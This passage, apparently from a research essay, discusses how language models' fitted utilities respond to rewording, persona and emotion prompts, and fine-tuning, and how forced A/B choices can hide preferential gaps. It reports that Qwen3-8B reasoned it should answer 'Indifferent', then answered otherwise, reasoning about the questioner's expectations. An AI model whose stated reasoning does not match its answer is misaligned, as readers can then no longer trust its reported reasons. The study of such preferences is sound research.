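Wording seems to matter less, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the labels and put them after long passages of computer code. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. Outcomes with similar utilities could still switch order between versions, so this result supports the overall ranking more than any single comparison.

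Telling a model how to feel has a much larger effect. When Tak and colleagues instructed a thinking model to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the payout. Mazeika and colleagues likewise told Llama 3.3 to answer as various politicians, and its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Although a model given such instructions may only be playing a part, companies routinely give their models a role, and the agent that acts is then the model together with its instructions. A designer who wants to know that agent's utilities should test it with the instructions it will have when it works.

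Further training also changes the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it had not seen in training. Buchanan and Foster trained the same model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched the target. Fitted utilities therefore apply only to one version of a model, but these results suggest that designers can specify some of them.

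### Preferences that a forced choice can hide

A language model that may answer only "A" or "B" has no way to indicate that it lacks a preference. Suppose it has a preferential gap between Thornley's Fabergé egg and wedding album, so it picks each half the time, even when a dollar is added to the egg, but always picks the egg with the dollar over the plain egg. Thurstone's model can fit these answers by giving the album's utility a very large variance and the eggs' utilities small ones. The album then wins about half its comparisons with either version of the egg, while the egg with the dollar almost always beats the plain one. A high score on held-out pairs would therefore not reveal the gap.

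The fit fails if the language model also reliably prefers the album with an extra dollar to the plain album, because choices between two outcomes with very large variances cannot be reliable. An experimenter can therefore look for gaps in the model's preferences by adding small improvements to both outcomes in a pair that seems tied. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but acknowledge that arbitrary choices could also produce it.

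Tak and colleagues let their models answer "Indifferent", which allowed a model to report a tie but not that it couldn't compare two options. The extra answer also caused confusion. When asked whether it preferred 20 or 30 dollars, Qwen3-8B wrote that it was an AI and could not receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then answered with the letter for 30 dollars. Its choice agrees with any sensible utility function for money, but the reasoning before it is about what the questioner expects.

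The same problem affects tests in which other people's money is at stake. Tak and colleagues had Qwen3-4B play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. The model was more likely to reject unfair splits when the researchers made it act sad or disgusted. A utility function that includes fairness could represent these rejections, but the splits came from the researchers, so the model never faced an opponent who might learn from its rejections. Tak and colleagues propose bargaining and repeated games between several agents as a next step. In those games, a model's utilities would also affect what the other agents do, as in matching pennies.
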